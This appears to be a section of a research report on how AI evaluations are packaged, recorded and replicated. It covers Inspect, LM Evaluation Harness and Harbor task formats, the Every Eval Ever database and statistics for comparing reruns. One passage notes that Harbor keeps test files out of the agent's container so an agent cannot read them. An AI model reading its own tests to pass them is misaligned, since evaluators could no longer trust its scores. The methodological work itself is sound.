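AI evaluation releases lack a common structure, as software engineering lab packages did. This does more damage in AI because people often compare scores across sources. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats in their collection of results. But the problem is easier to fix than it was for lab packages. A harness writes its logs in a regular form, so a short program can translate thousands of them into a shared format, whereas somebody had to reorganise the Uruguayan team's dissertations, spreadsheets and emails by hand.

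Public benchmarks have a smaller gap in guidance than lab packages did. Much of what is missing is a few settings and a harness, which a developer could supply in an afternoon if it had kept its logs. In-house safety tests have a different problem, because system cards often explain them fairly well but don't supply them. Lab packages supplied the programs and forms but explained them too little. Better instructions would do little for a replicator who has no test items to run, so developers would have to release the material or let a trusted outsider use it.

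The record of replications is worse. Lab packages mostly failed to mention replications that existed, but for AI evaluations there is often no second measurement to mention. When Anthropic reprints a rival's score, two companies have published the number but only one has measured it. Developers do usefully retest their own older models, but this cannot provide the outside confirmation that Brooks and colleagues wanted. The change log in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers the company's own corrections and additions. An outsider who reran HealthBench and got a different score would have to publish it somewhere else, and readers of the card would need to know to look for it.

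## What would a standard package for an AI evaluation contain?

Evaluators already have good formats for the parts of a test that software can run, including the items, prompts, scoring rules and computing environment. They have no settled format for explaining why a test works the way it does, what a replicator can safely change, or how close a replicated score should be to the original. A standard package could reuse many existing files and would mainly add these explanations.

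### A factual quiz in Inspect

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its basic unit, described in UK AISI's *Tasks*, is a short program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

UK AISI uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as an example. The program takes each question from one column of the dataset and the correct answer from another. The solver is whatever produces the model's answer. Here it only sends the question and collects the reply, but in a test of an agent it would include the scaffold. Because the replies are free text, the scorer uses another model to compare each one with the correct answer. Inspect saves a log with the settings in a header, followed by a record of each question.

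Settings can come from the task's own code, from changes a user makes in Python, from environment variables (values stored on the user's computer), or from the command that starts the run. Each overrides the ones before it, so a replicator who has only the task's code can't be sure which settings applied. For example, Inspect looks for a settings file in the current folder and, if there isn't one, in the folders above it. A researcher could have set the temperature there, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and forgotten about it. Someone who ran the same task on another computer could then unknowingly use a different temperature.

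The log solves this problem because it records the settings that Inspect actually used. One command extracts them to a file, which a replicator can use to start a new run. Authors can also leave the model out of the file so that others can apply a paper's settings to newer models. A replicator can also run a different scorer on a saved log.

Inspect has no dedicated place for the original score, the reasons behind the design, or how large a difference in scores should worry a replicator. Many tasks also download their data. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for a shared collection of Inspect tests, recommends specifying an exact version of the data so that later edits don't change the test. That version could still be deleted, so a self-contained package would need its own copy of the data.

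### A task file for LM Evaluation Harness

LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, puts most of a test into one text file with named fields. The harness's *Your First Task* includes a complete file for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The file's nine lines specify where to get the data, how to lay out the passage and question, which answers to offer, and the task's version.

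The file specifies the prompt down to the spacing. This would have helped with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, since two teams with the same file and the same version of the harness will normally send the model the same text. But a user can change the format on the command line, for example from lettered options to free-text answers, without editing the file. For multiple-choice tests, the harness also reports two accuracies by default, one of which adjusts for the length of the answers. A replicator therefore needs the file, the original command and the name of the metric.

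Even a short file contains choices that need explaining. The BoolQ file tests the model on the "validation" portion of the data, although most readers would expect the "test" portion. This is probably because the benchmark's organisers kept the official test answers private, but the file doesn't give a reason.

The guide's example for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has a more important rule, under which the harness stops the model at the first blank line. A model that leaves a blank line in its working would be cut off before its answer and get no credit. Anyone running the file on a new model needs to know why the rule exists and whether they can relax it. With the rule in place, they may be measuring the model's layout habits, but changing it may make their score incomparable with the published one.

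LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists more than 30 fields for a task file, but none for an expected score or the reasons for a choice, although authors could put both in a free-form field for extra information. The file also leaves out the model and most details of how it runs. One task file can take settings from another. In the guide's example, the file for MMLU's anatomy questions has only three lines and takes the rest from a template, so a replicator would need both files.

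### An agent task in Harbor

Tests of agents also need a computer for the agent to work on. Harbor, a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, represents each task as a folder, whose contents Harbor's *Overview* describes:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | What the agent has to do |
| `task.toml` | The task's name, time limits and computing resources |
| `environment/` | A recipe for the container in which the agent works |
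| `tests/` | A script that checks the result and produces a score |
| `solution/` | A reference solution |

Harbor starts the container, lets the agent work in it, and then runs the test script, which writes the score to a file. In the sample task in Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*, the agent has 30 minutes, one processor and two gigabytes of memory. These limits are part of the test, because an agent that needs 40 minutes will fail however capable it is. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the format prevents authors from copying the tests into the container, a common mistake under the older system that could have let an agent read them.

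The reference solution is especially useful to a replicator, who can run it before testing any model to see whether it gets full marks. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the container, the tests or the solution, and a model's score would be hard to interpret. People who convert a benchmark to Harbor's format are normally expected to show that every reference solution passes.

But a passing solution does not show that a task is fair. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose tests looked for particular labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. An agent that fixed the problem correctly without them would fail, even though a reference solution that included them would pass. The researchers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks that human reviewers examined as broken.

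Harbor describes its tasks as self-contained, and they are closer to that than most research code. They don't require Harbor itself, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* documents the same folders for use with Inspect. But the sample container recipe downloads a base system and installs current software at build time, so it could produce a different container two years later. Saving the finished container as well would avoid this. The task folder also excludes the agent and the model, which users choose separately. This makes it easy to test many agents on one task, but a replicator also needs the file that records which agent and model the original team used.

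### What maintainers learned from porting

Porting a benchmark is a good test of its documentation, because the person doing it needs much the same information as a replicator. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running Inspect Evals, which had more than 70 evaluations by the end of that period. Many came from volunteers, who worked for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each volunteer had to write a plan before coding that covered the scoring and how to verify the result.

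To check a port, contributors ran a leading model and expected a score within 5% of the original. Abbas and colleagues found that larger differences were fairly common, because authors had not published details such as the temperature or the exact online service they had used. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had found it painful to port its own evaluations into its partners' frameworks, and that it hoped Inspect would become the usual format for sharing them.

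The 5% rule is hard to apply to small samples. To save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of a test, or as much as $100 would buy. A fifth of a 200-task test is 40 tasks, and a score of about 60% on 40 tasks has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of nearly 8 points, so even a perfect port would often miss the original score by more than 5 points. In agent tests, the model also sometimes failed every task in the sample. Two scores of zero match, but broken tools could have caused both, so contributors had to read the logs to check that the agent had had a fair chance.

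The collection later outgrew its original design. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports that the collection had more than 120 evaluations when it stopped accepting code for new ones on 8 May 2026. One reason was that stable results require fixed versions of software libraries, but evaluations in a single package have to share libraries, and a version that suits one evaluation can break another. The maintainers also could not check every submission thoroughly without making the process slow and off-putting.

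Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* included some demanding checks, such as a required report on whether the test measured what its name suggested and a required analysis of each tested model's transcripts. The maintainers have since moved the detailed standards to a template for authors and no longer enforce them, according to the project's *Technical Contribution Guide*.

Authors who contribute to Inspect Evals now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact version. The file can also include results, labelled with the version that produced them. Automated checks confirm that the version exists, and Anthropic's model Claude checks whether the code matches the description and is safe to run. Inspect Evals also asks authors to explain the data, scorer, options and validation in their own documentation, but most quality standards are now advisory.

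This solves the library problem, because each evaluation has its own installation. The main weakness is that the author can delete the repository, and the register would then point to something that no longer exists. The maintainers' experience also suggests that a standard package should have a small compulsory core. Solari's template took 70 hours to fill in for one experiment, and people who publish AI evaluations are unlikely to be more willing to spend that long than software engineering researchers.

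A common format saves the most work when many people use it. Shi and colleagues report that Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks by May 2026. Connecting every agent to every benchmark separately could have taken about 1,760 pieces of code. With a shared format, each agent and each benchmark needs only one, or about 102 in total. Lab packages never had this advantage, because a shared layout could help people find material in a package, but they still had to run the experiment themselves.

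### From lab package to files

Solari's seven modules map fairly naturally onto files for an AI evaluation. In the table, "suggested" marks an extrapolation from lab packages that is not yet established practice.

| Module | Files for an AI evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A README covering the purpose, data, scoring, known problems and basic commands | Existing practice |
| Theory | A design log with the reason for each major choice | Exists as optional guidance |
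| Education | The system prompt, worked examples and tool descriptions, which prepare a model somewhat as training prepares participants | The files exist, but grouping them this way is suggested |
| Experiment: materials | Task code, data, container, scorer, any judge's instructions, and the settings used | Existing practice, though often incomplete |
| Experiment: guidance | An adaptation guide and a rule for judging reruns | Suggested, using parts from Inspect Evals and Harbor |
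| Evolution | A version number and a list of changes | Existing practice |
| Replications | Settings, per-item results and a run record for each rerun, with a note of any changes | Exists for some ports, but suggested for outsiders' reruns |
| Aggregations | A script that compares all the runs | Suggested |

The design log comes from Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, which the maintainers now treat as legacy guidance. Each entry should give the date of a decision, the reason for it, the alternatives and the likely effect on results. An entry for the GSM8K task could explain the blank-line rule in two sentences. Writing it during development would take a few minutes, whereas the Uruguayan team had to reconstruct its reasons more than a year later.

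For the evolution module, Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out a system that labels each version with a number and a letter, such as 2-A. The number goes up when a change, such as a correction to the scorer, could make new scores incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when users may have to alter their commands. A replicator can tell from the number whether a score from version 1 is comparable with their own.

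Harbor does part of what the replications module would do. People who port a benchmark upload the settings and results from both the original and the port. The dataset's page can link to these, as Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* page does, so people who download the dataset can find the comparison. A standard package could do the same for reruns by people with no connection to the original team.

The adaptation guide would need the most new writing. Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* comes closest. It requires authors to let users replace components such as the scorer without editing the original code, and to make any settings taken from a paper explicit. But it mainly concerns how to change a test, and a replicator also needs to know whether the new score will still mean the same thing.

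Suppose the test consists of 200 programming tasks, with a 30-minute limit and a judging model that marks the quality of the code. The guide could let replicators with a small budget run a random 50 tasks, provided they compare the result with the original scores on the same 50. It could explain that a longer time limit makes a different test, because the authors chose 30 minutes to see which agents work efficiently. If the judging model is no longer available, the guide could instruct replicators to re-mark the saved answers with its replacement and report how often the marks differ. Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 answers marked by people, or by a stronger judge, to check a judging model, and a package could include such a set.

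Nobody can foresee every change a replicator will want to make, but a pilot of about five tasks is an easy way to find gaps in the package. A colleague or an AI agent gets the package, a clean computer and no other help, and the authors record everything the newcomer has to ask or guess.

### Deciding whether a rerun matches

Harbor has the most explicit rule for comparing two sets of scores, though the rule is meant for ports, not for checks on published results. Before starting, the person doing the port confirms that both versions use the same agent, dated model, tools, prompts and settings. They typically run each version three times. The versions match if their score ranges overlap, so scores of 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1 would match 43.8, 45.0 and 45.6.

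These figures come from Harbor's own example, which gives the first average as 45.2 with a standard error of 1.3. By Harbor's formula, the standard error should be about 0.6. The mistake is harmless in an example, but readers can catch it only because the example includes the individual scores, which is a good reason to publish them.

The overlap rule is simple, but its strictness depends on how many runs each version gets. If two equivalent versions have three independent runs each, their ranges will fail to overlap about 10% of the time by chance. With two runs each, this rises to 33%, and with five it falls below 1%. More runs also widen the ranges, which makes it easier for a port with a small but real fault to pass.

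People who check a published score often have only one original run to compare with. They can still learn a lot if the package includes per-item results. In an invented example, an agent passes 124 of 200 tasks in the published run, or 62%. A replicator gets 116, or 58%. Abbas and colleagues' 5% rule gives no clear answer, since the drop is 4 percentage points but 6.5% of the original score. The per-item results show where the difference came from:

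| | Passed in the rerun | Failed in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed in the published run** | 106 | 18 |
| **Failed in the published run** | 10 | 66 |

The runs agree on 172 tasks, which contribute nothing to the drop. The question is whether 18 losses and 10 gains are more lopsided than chance would produce. Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same method works for two runs of one model. It takes the difference on each task, which is 1, 0 or −1, and measures how much these differences vary. If *b* tasks passed only in the first run, *c* passed only in the second, and there are *n* tasks altogether, then

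standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With 18, 10 and 200, this is √27.68 / 200, or about 2.6 percentage points. The 4-point drop is about one and a half standard errors, which is within ordinary noise. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from a drop of 9.2 points to a gain of 1.2. So the replicator has no good evidence of a problem, but can't rule out a fairly large one.

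If the original team published only the 62%, the replicator has to treat the runs as independent. The calculation then uses the two pass rates:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200)

Without per-item results, the standard error is about 4.9 points, nearly twice as large, because some tasks are much harder than others and the calculation can't account for both runs having the same hard tasks. The interval now runs from a drop of 13.6 points to a gain of 5.6.

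A 4-point drop is acceptable under both methods here, but their results would differ for a slightly larger one. If 20 tasks had passed only in the first run and 8 only in the second, the score would have fallen by 6 points. The paired standard error would still be about 2.6 points, so the replicator would have reason to investigate. Without per-item results, the drop would be only 1.2 standard errors and would look unremarkable.

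Repeating each task reduces the uncertainty further. If the runs differ only by chance, averaging five attempts per task in both the original and the replication would reduce the paired standard error from 2.6 points to about 1.2. If only the replicator makes five attempts, it falls only to 2.0, because the noise in the original run remains. The original team can therefore make every later check more precise by publishing several runs.

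The list of changed tasks also helps diagnose a difference. Harbor advises checking which tasks passed on only one side and running the most variable ones on their own five to ten times. In the invented example, the replicator could start with the 18 tasks that passed only in the published run. If the agent ran out of time on 12 of them, the likely cause would be a slower computer or online service, even though the overall drop was small enough to be chance.

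## Would a common results format get replications recorded?

A common format has already brought many AI evaluation results into one public database, but few come from a second, independent test of the same model, and most lack settings that a replicator would need. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, launched the format and the database in February 2026, both under the name Every Eval Ever. They are the most direct attempt so far to give AI evaluations a place to record each new run of a test, which lab packages lacked.

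### What a run record holds

In the format that Batzner and colleagues describe, each run of an evaluation has its own structured file, or run record, with five blocks of information:

| Block | What it records | Why a replicator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the contributor has the original log or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard | To tell a new measurement from a reprinted one |
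| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it | To test the same model in the same way |
| Configuration | Settings such as the temperature and the maximum answer length | To run the test again |
| Results | The score, its metric and whether higher is better | To compare like with like |
| Per-item data (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each item | To find where two runs differ |

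The results block is useful because one metric name can cover several calculations. One example is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that start from the same underlying number for the model Llama-2-7B. One averages it over tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and gives 5.47, while the other averages it over words and gives 8.79. A replicator who got 8.79 and knew only that the published perplexity was 5.47 could easily conclude that something had gone wrong.

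Batzner and colleagues used per-item data to check their own reruns of some published results. A separate database, OpenEval, is organised entirely around test items. It has more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks and over 8 million responses, and its format has fields for the exact input, the settings and any model used as a judge.

The most important field for recording replications is who ran the test. Batzner and colleagues give it three options: the model's developer, an independent party, or the contributors of the record. These overlap, since a developer that submits its own run fits both the first and the third. Reuel and colleagues, who use the same records, list the third option as "collaborative" instead.

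The maintainers know about the problem. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, has 79 open comments on the format and notes an unresolved request for a clearer definition of this field. It also mentions a proposed correction to records from LLM Stats, a site that collects scores from elsewhere. Suppose a developer measures its own model and LLM Stats reprints the score. If the record names LLM Stats as the evaluator, the developer's own score will look like independent confirmation. The correction would label the result according to who originally ran the test and name LLM Stats only as the collector. LLM Stats supplied only about 3,000 of the records, but the same mistake could happen with any score copied from another source.

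### Adding and correcting records

Contributors rarely need to fill in the file by hand. Converters translate logs from three common harnesses (HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect), and volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards.

A validation program then checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted. It flags likely duplicates to contributors but does not reject them, because two records of the same model on the same benchmark may come from separate runs.

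Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody edits its results. To fix a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the maintainers link the old one to its replacement. If a record came from faulty data, they mark it as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it. Anyone who used the old figure in an analysis can therefore still find it. The package in the Madrid trial had no such system.

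The database also keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B have separate records, each naming the harness used. The maintainers do not decide which of two sound runs is correct. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developer to submit a new run. This policy is sensible for replications, because a database with one official score per model would hide the disagreements that replicators most need to see. The dispute procedure was untested when Batzner and colleagues described it, as nobody had yet disputed a record.

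### Many results, few settings

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 reporting formats. The number of models is somewhat inflated. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most frequently tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, evidently the same model spelled two ways.

Names and sources are nearly always present, but settings usually aren't:

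| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the online service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, so a format with a few dozen results counts as much as one with 100,000. This makes the records look more complete than they are. The inference platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of individual results, because the largest sources leave it out.

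Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records, which explains much of the database's size. Reuel and colleagues found no temperature for 93.9% of the results they examined, so requiring the temperature would have excluded nearly all of them. An incomplete record can still show which models have been tested on a benchmark, or whether two published scores disagree.

It is much less useful to a replicator, who would have to guess the missing settings. Explaining a disagreement is even harder, because it requires the settings from both runs. If each of two records had a 23% chance of including the temperature, and the chances were independent, both would include it only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, a reader could see that the scores differed but could not tell whether temperature was the reason. (At least the gap is visible, since the format leaves an unknown setting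 blank and does not fill in a default.)

### Evaluation Cards

A database that accepts incomplete records needs a way to show readers which ones they can rely on. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards for this purpose. The system combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and calculates four signals:

| Signal | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
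| Reproducibility | Does the record include the basic settings for a rerun? | It ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 descriptive fields are filled in for the benchmark? | It counts fields and does not judge the benchmark's quality |
| Provenance | Who reported the result? | It depends on contributors to describe their role correctly |
| Comparability | Do scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%? | It ignores chance variation, which is large in small tests |

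The cards come in two versions. The one for researchers lists the missing settings and, where two scores disagree, the known differences between the set-ups. The one for readers such as policy officials might include a plain explanation that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the cards never estimate a missing score, and they show developers' and outsiders' results in separate rows.

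The finding that nearly all results lack at least one basic setting comes from the reproducibility signal. The gaps are worst for agent benchmarks, where none of the results included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. A replicator would not know, for instance, whether the agent had ten minutes or two hours for each task.

The provenance signal shows that independent checks are rare and that reliance on developers varies by topic. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure offers limited reassurance because the database mostly covers public benchmarks, and outsiders cannot report scores on private tests such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks.

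The finding that organisations disagree about half the time comes from the comparability signal, and it covers only 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. Among all combinations of model and benchmark reported by more than one party, Reuel and colleagues found a difference of over 5% between parties in only 7.2%, presumably because many of these combinations have no two scores that can be compared directly. There are too few independent results to say how often a check would confirm a typical published score.

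### Community Evals

In the same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched Community Evals, a different system that stores scores alongside the model. A benchmark's owner registers the dataset with a file that describes how to run the test, in a format based on Inspect. Anyone can then propose a score for a model by submitting a small file to the model's repository, and the score appears on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard.

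InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes these submissions as transparent, versioned and reproducible. The first two are fair, because the files are in Git, which keeps a history of changes. Whether a result is reproducible depends on the submitter. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, only the dataset, the task and the score are compulsory. The exact version of the data, notes on the set-up and a link to the logs are optional.

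The main attraction for a replicator is visibility, because a contradictory score appears where people go to download the model, labelled as a community result. But the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* points out that the model's owner can close the submission or hide the result. The owner, who has the most to lose from a failed replication, therefore has some control over whether visitors see it.

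A "verified" label can also mislead, because neither Hugging Face nor EvalEval requires a second team to have repeated the test. Hugging Face marks a score as "verified" if the test ran on its own computing service with Inspect. The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that organisations earn its checkmark by submitting data through their official account, so the checkmark is evidence of who sent the score rather than how the test ran.

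Community Evals also leaves out most frontier models. Each score has to go in a model repository, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not put their main models on Hugging Face. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 of the official benchmarks, covers only open models. EvalEval's tool for copying results from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face supports four benchmarks and sets aside any model with no matching repository. If a different score is already there, the tool flags the result and the contributor has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

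### What did the replicator change?

Every Eval Ever and Community Evals both treat a replication as simply another result. Software engineers have asked for more than this. In 2010 Jeffrey Carver proposed guidelines for reporting replications, after finding that published reports varied widely in what they covered. Carver, Juristo and colleagues, in *Replications of software engineering experiments*, summarise the four types of information that he recommended:

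- **The original study:** its questions, participants, design, materials, context and results.
- **The replication:** why the team did it, how much contact it had with the original researchers, and what it changed.
- **A comparison:** which results agreed and which did not.
- **Conclusions across the studies:** anything that a reader could not learn from either study alone.

Carver and colleagues tried the guidelines in a special issue of a journal and then surveyed 18 authors and 28 reviewers. Of the 17 authors who followed the guidelines, 16 found them helpful. Of the 24 reviewers whose paper followed them, 16 thought the guidelines made reviewing easier and two thought they made it harder. The reviewers' most common complaint was that the guidelines did not cover reports of several replications at once. Carver was one of the issue's editors, so authors had some reason to be polite, but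 the response was good.

A run record covers parts of the first type and supplies the numbers for the third. It has no standard field for the reason for a replication, contact with the original team, or deliberate changes. The replications in Valencia and Seville showed that such contact can affect both how a study runs and how independent its result is.

*A Model-Based Approach for Specifying Changes in Replications of Empirical Studies* (Cruz, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on what a replication changes. For each change, the replicator fills in a template with the original situation, the new situation, the purpose of the change and the part of the study that changed, such as the participants, the procedure or the context. The replicator also rates the change's effect on each type of validity from −3 to +3 and explains the rating.

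One of Cruz and colleagues' examples is an experiment on whether mindfulness helps software engineering students. The original students practised for 10 minutes a day, four days a week, for four weeks. The replication used 12-minute sessions over six weeks to make any effect stronger. Cruz and colleagues rated this change as a moderate improvement in two types of validity.

They tested the template on 92 changes from 23 replications, including some in agricultural biology. An early version could properly describe only 76% of the changes in experiments with people. The revised template could describe all 92, but this test was slightly generous because they had revised it to fit many of the same changes. The ratings are also subjective, and the totals their software calculates across a family of experiments are only a rough guide. Their most useful finding is that published replications rarely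 stated the purpose of a change.

For AI evaluations, software could fill in much of this template. If two run records are complete, a program can compare them and list every setting that differs, which the research version of Evaluation Cards already does for some fields. But the comparison can't show why the replicator changed a setting. Suppose the original agent had 30 minutes per task and the replicator allowed 60. The replicator may have wanted to see whether slower agents could finish, which is a new question, or may have had a slower computer and wanted to keep the test equally hard. The replicator's record would look the same in either case, but one added sentence could give the reason.

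### Inside the package or outside it?

Solari's standard put reports of replications inside the lab package, along with an evolution module that summarised them. Readers get everything in one download, but the owner has to keep the package up to date. A package in a long-term archive has to stay fixed so that people can cite an exact version. Replications come later, usually from people with no right to edit the package. The owner might also be slow to add a result that contradicts their own.

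An outside registry avoids these problems because anyone can add a record at any time. It can also find unlabelled replications, like the ones in Mäntylä and colleagues' review, if it groups results by model and benchmark and recognises different spellings of the same name. Reuel and colleagues had to build a separate system for matching names before they could compare results.

But a registry, like Muttakin and colleagues' repair notes, helps only people who know to look there. Registries can also close, and a record is hard to interpret if it does not identify exactly what the replicator ran.

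Using both is probably best. The package would contain the run record for the original result and a permanent link to a registry page. Each replicator would add a record to the registry, giving the package version, the identifier of the original run, and each change and its purpose. The owner could include a copy of all the records so far in each new version of the package, in case the registry disappeared.

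Every Eval Ever already has much of what it would need to record replications. Every record has a unique identifier, and corrected records have a field that points to the record they replace. A similar field pointing to the run being repeated would be a small addition. For now, contributors can put this information in a free-form field, but a search would not reliably find it there.

### Who submits results, and why?

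An obvious objection is that developers have little reason to take part. A detailed record takes some effort and gives rivals and critics something to check. The list of sources in Every Eval Ever supports this:

| Source of the results | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers | 71.2% |
| Hugging Face | 12.0% |
| Vals AI, a testing firm | 3.6% |
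| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | 3.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.05% |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on the list, although OpenAI's GPT-4o is the model tested most often. Google DeepMind accounts for 108 runs. Even these may not have been submitted by the company, because the list shows where results came from, and volunteers may have collected them.

The database therefore grew very large without much help from developers, so the objection is wrong about coverage. Volunteers can copy any published score, but they can't copy unpublished settings, and for a model behind an online service, the developer may be the only one who knows how it ran its tests. Developers' reluctance mainly results in the blank fields that Reuel and colleagues found in their records.

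EvalEval offers co-authorship of its papers for substantial contributions, which is valuable to an academic but probably means little to a company. Its verified checkmark is aimed at organisations, but there is no evidence yet on whether it persuades them to contribute. Sharing results could also save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in the database would cost about $221,000 to $368,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark, so agent tests would cost far more. However, most of the savings would go to people other than the contributor, as with lab packages.

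Outsiders may be easier to persuade if they have somewhere to send their work. Carver and colleagues received 16 submissions for their special issue on replications, more than they had expected. They accepted four, and in all four the replicators had been in contact with the original researchers or included one of them. This fits the wider pattern in software engineering, where the original researchers conducted 94 of the 133 replications published between 1994 and 2010. A dedicated venue seems to attract more replications, but it may not attract many from researchers with no connection to the original ones.

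The special issue also suggests what might get developers to report their results in full. Carver and colleagues found it puzzling that researchers generally approve of reporting guidelines but often don't follow them. Yet 17 of the 18 authors in the survey did follow them, and one of the main reasons they gave was the request in the call for papers. The owner of a popular leaderboard, like a journal editor, could refuse scores submitted without settings and per-item results. Hugging Face already validates the files that benchmark owners submit and decides which benchmarks become official, so it could set such a rule for scores too.

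## What can change the score when the same package is run again?

The same package can give a different score on a second run, even if it records all the settings. Some causes lie outside any package, such as the computers that run an online model. Others are easy to overlook, such as the version of a library that helps select the test items.

Batzner and colleagues found examples of both when they reran published results from HELM, a harness from Stanford University. They tested three open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, for a total of 42 comparisons. In 39 of these, they could match items using a code computed from each prompt and its correct answer. They then counted how often the official score for an item equalled the new one.

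### What went wrong in the HELM rerun

The other three comparisons all involved Entity-Matching, a test that uses pairs of product listings. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items themselves matched. HELM selects the items by merging tables of products and drawing rows with a fixed random seed, which should give the same sample every time. But a newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, puts the rows in a different order, so the same seed picks different products. When the team went back to an older version, HELM drew the original items.

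Anyone who had matched the two runs by identification number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. A package can prevent this by including the 1,000 items as well as the procedure for drawing them.

The largest disagreement among the matched items was for Pythia on a reasoning test. The official records contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low but above zero. The official answers were empty because Pythia's text began with a line break and HELM's settings ended each answer at the first line break. The official run had apparently used an online host, Together.ai, whereas the team ran the model on its own computers. The converted results showed that the answers were empty, but the team had to search HELM's own run files to find out why.

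On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. HELM runs the test at a temperature of 1, which makes answers vary, and this variation is enough to explain the disagreement. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of getting each question right on any run. Two runs agree if both succeed (0.04 × 0.04) or both fail (0.96 × 0.96), which adds up to about 92%. Differences in difficulty between real questions raise the agreement, because very easy and very hard questions nearly always have the same outcome. The two runs also differed slightly, because the official files kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five.

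Several other comparisons did not fully agree, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine why. They checked some of the items and found real changes in the answers, mostly from Pythia. The serving software was a plausible cause, but they could not rule out a different copy of the weights or different numerical precision. These were single-question tests of models that anyone can download, so most frontier evaluations should be harder to diagnose.

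### Grading the same work again

A coding test adds another source of variation because the scorer has to run the agent's code. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this variation separately in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using saved results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies itself and the better versions are kept. Each version had tried to fix faults from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The saved results included every version's patches (proposed code changes) and the original verdicts.

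Ding and colleagues selected 1,929 of these evaluations and ran the tests on each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. They never called a model, so this was a reproduction. The verdict changed between runs in only two evaluations, both from the same task.

Another 23 (1.2%) gave a verdict that differed from the archived one in all six runs. Seven of these followed a revision to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the researchers' isolated containers could not reach. The last seven, all on one task, had no clear cause and did not recur when a colleague repeated the work on a second computer. Using newly built containers for the same tasks changed 16 verdicts (0.8%).

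None of this affected the two decisions the researchers checked, the choice of the best agent version and the ranking of three system variants. But neither decision was close. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to erase the lead. Ding and colleagues point out that their result does not cover close decisions. On many leaderboards, a 1% change in verdicts could easily swap two neighbouring entries.

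### What a package can fix

The sources of variation differ in how much a package can do about them:

| Source of variation | What a package can fix | What it can only record | What needs the developer's or host's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Open weights | The dated name of an online model | Keeping a retired version available |
| Hosting provider | The choice of provider | Errors, cut-off answers and billed text | Stable serving software; disclosure of hidden prompts |
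| Numerical noise | Precision, software and hardware for a self-hosted model | The spread of scores over several runs | Consistent arithmetic on an online service |
| Computing limits | The agent's memory, processors and time | The online model's response times | Reserved capacity |
| Judging model | An open-weight judge and its instructions | An online judge's verdicts | Keeping that judge available |
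| Websites | Copies of known files and pages | The date and results of open-ended searches | Continued access to a changing site |
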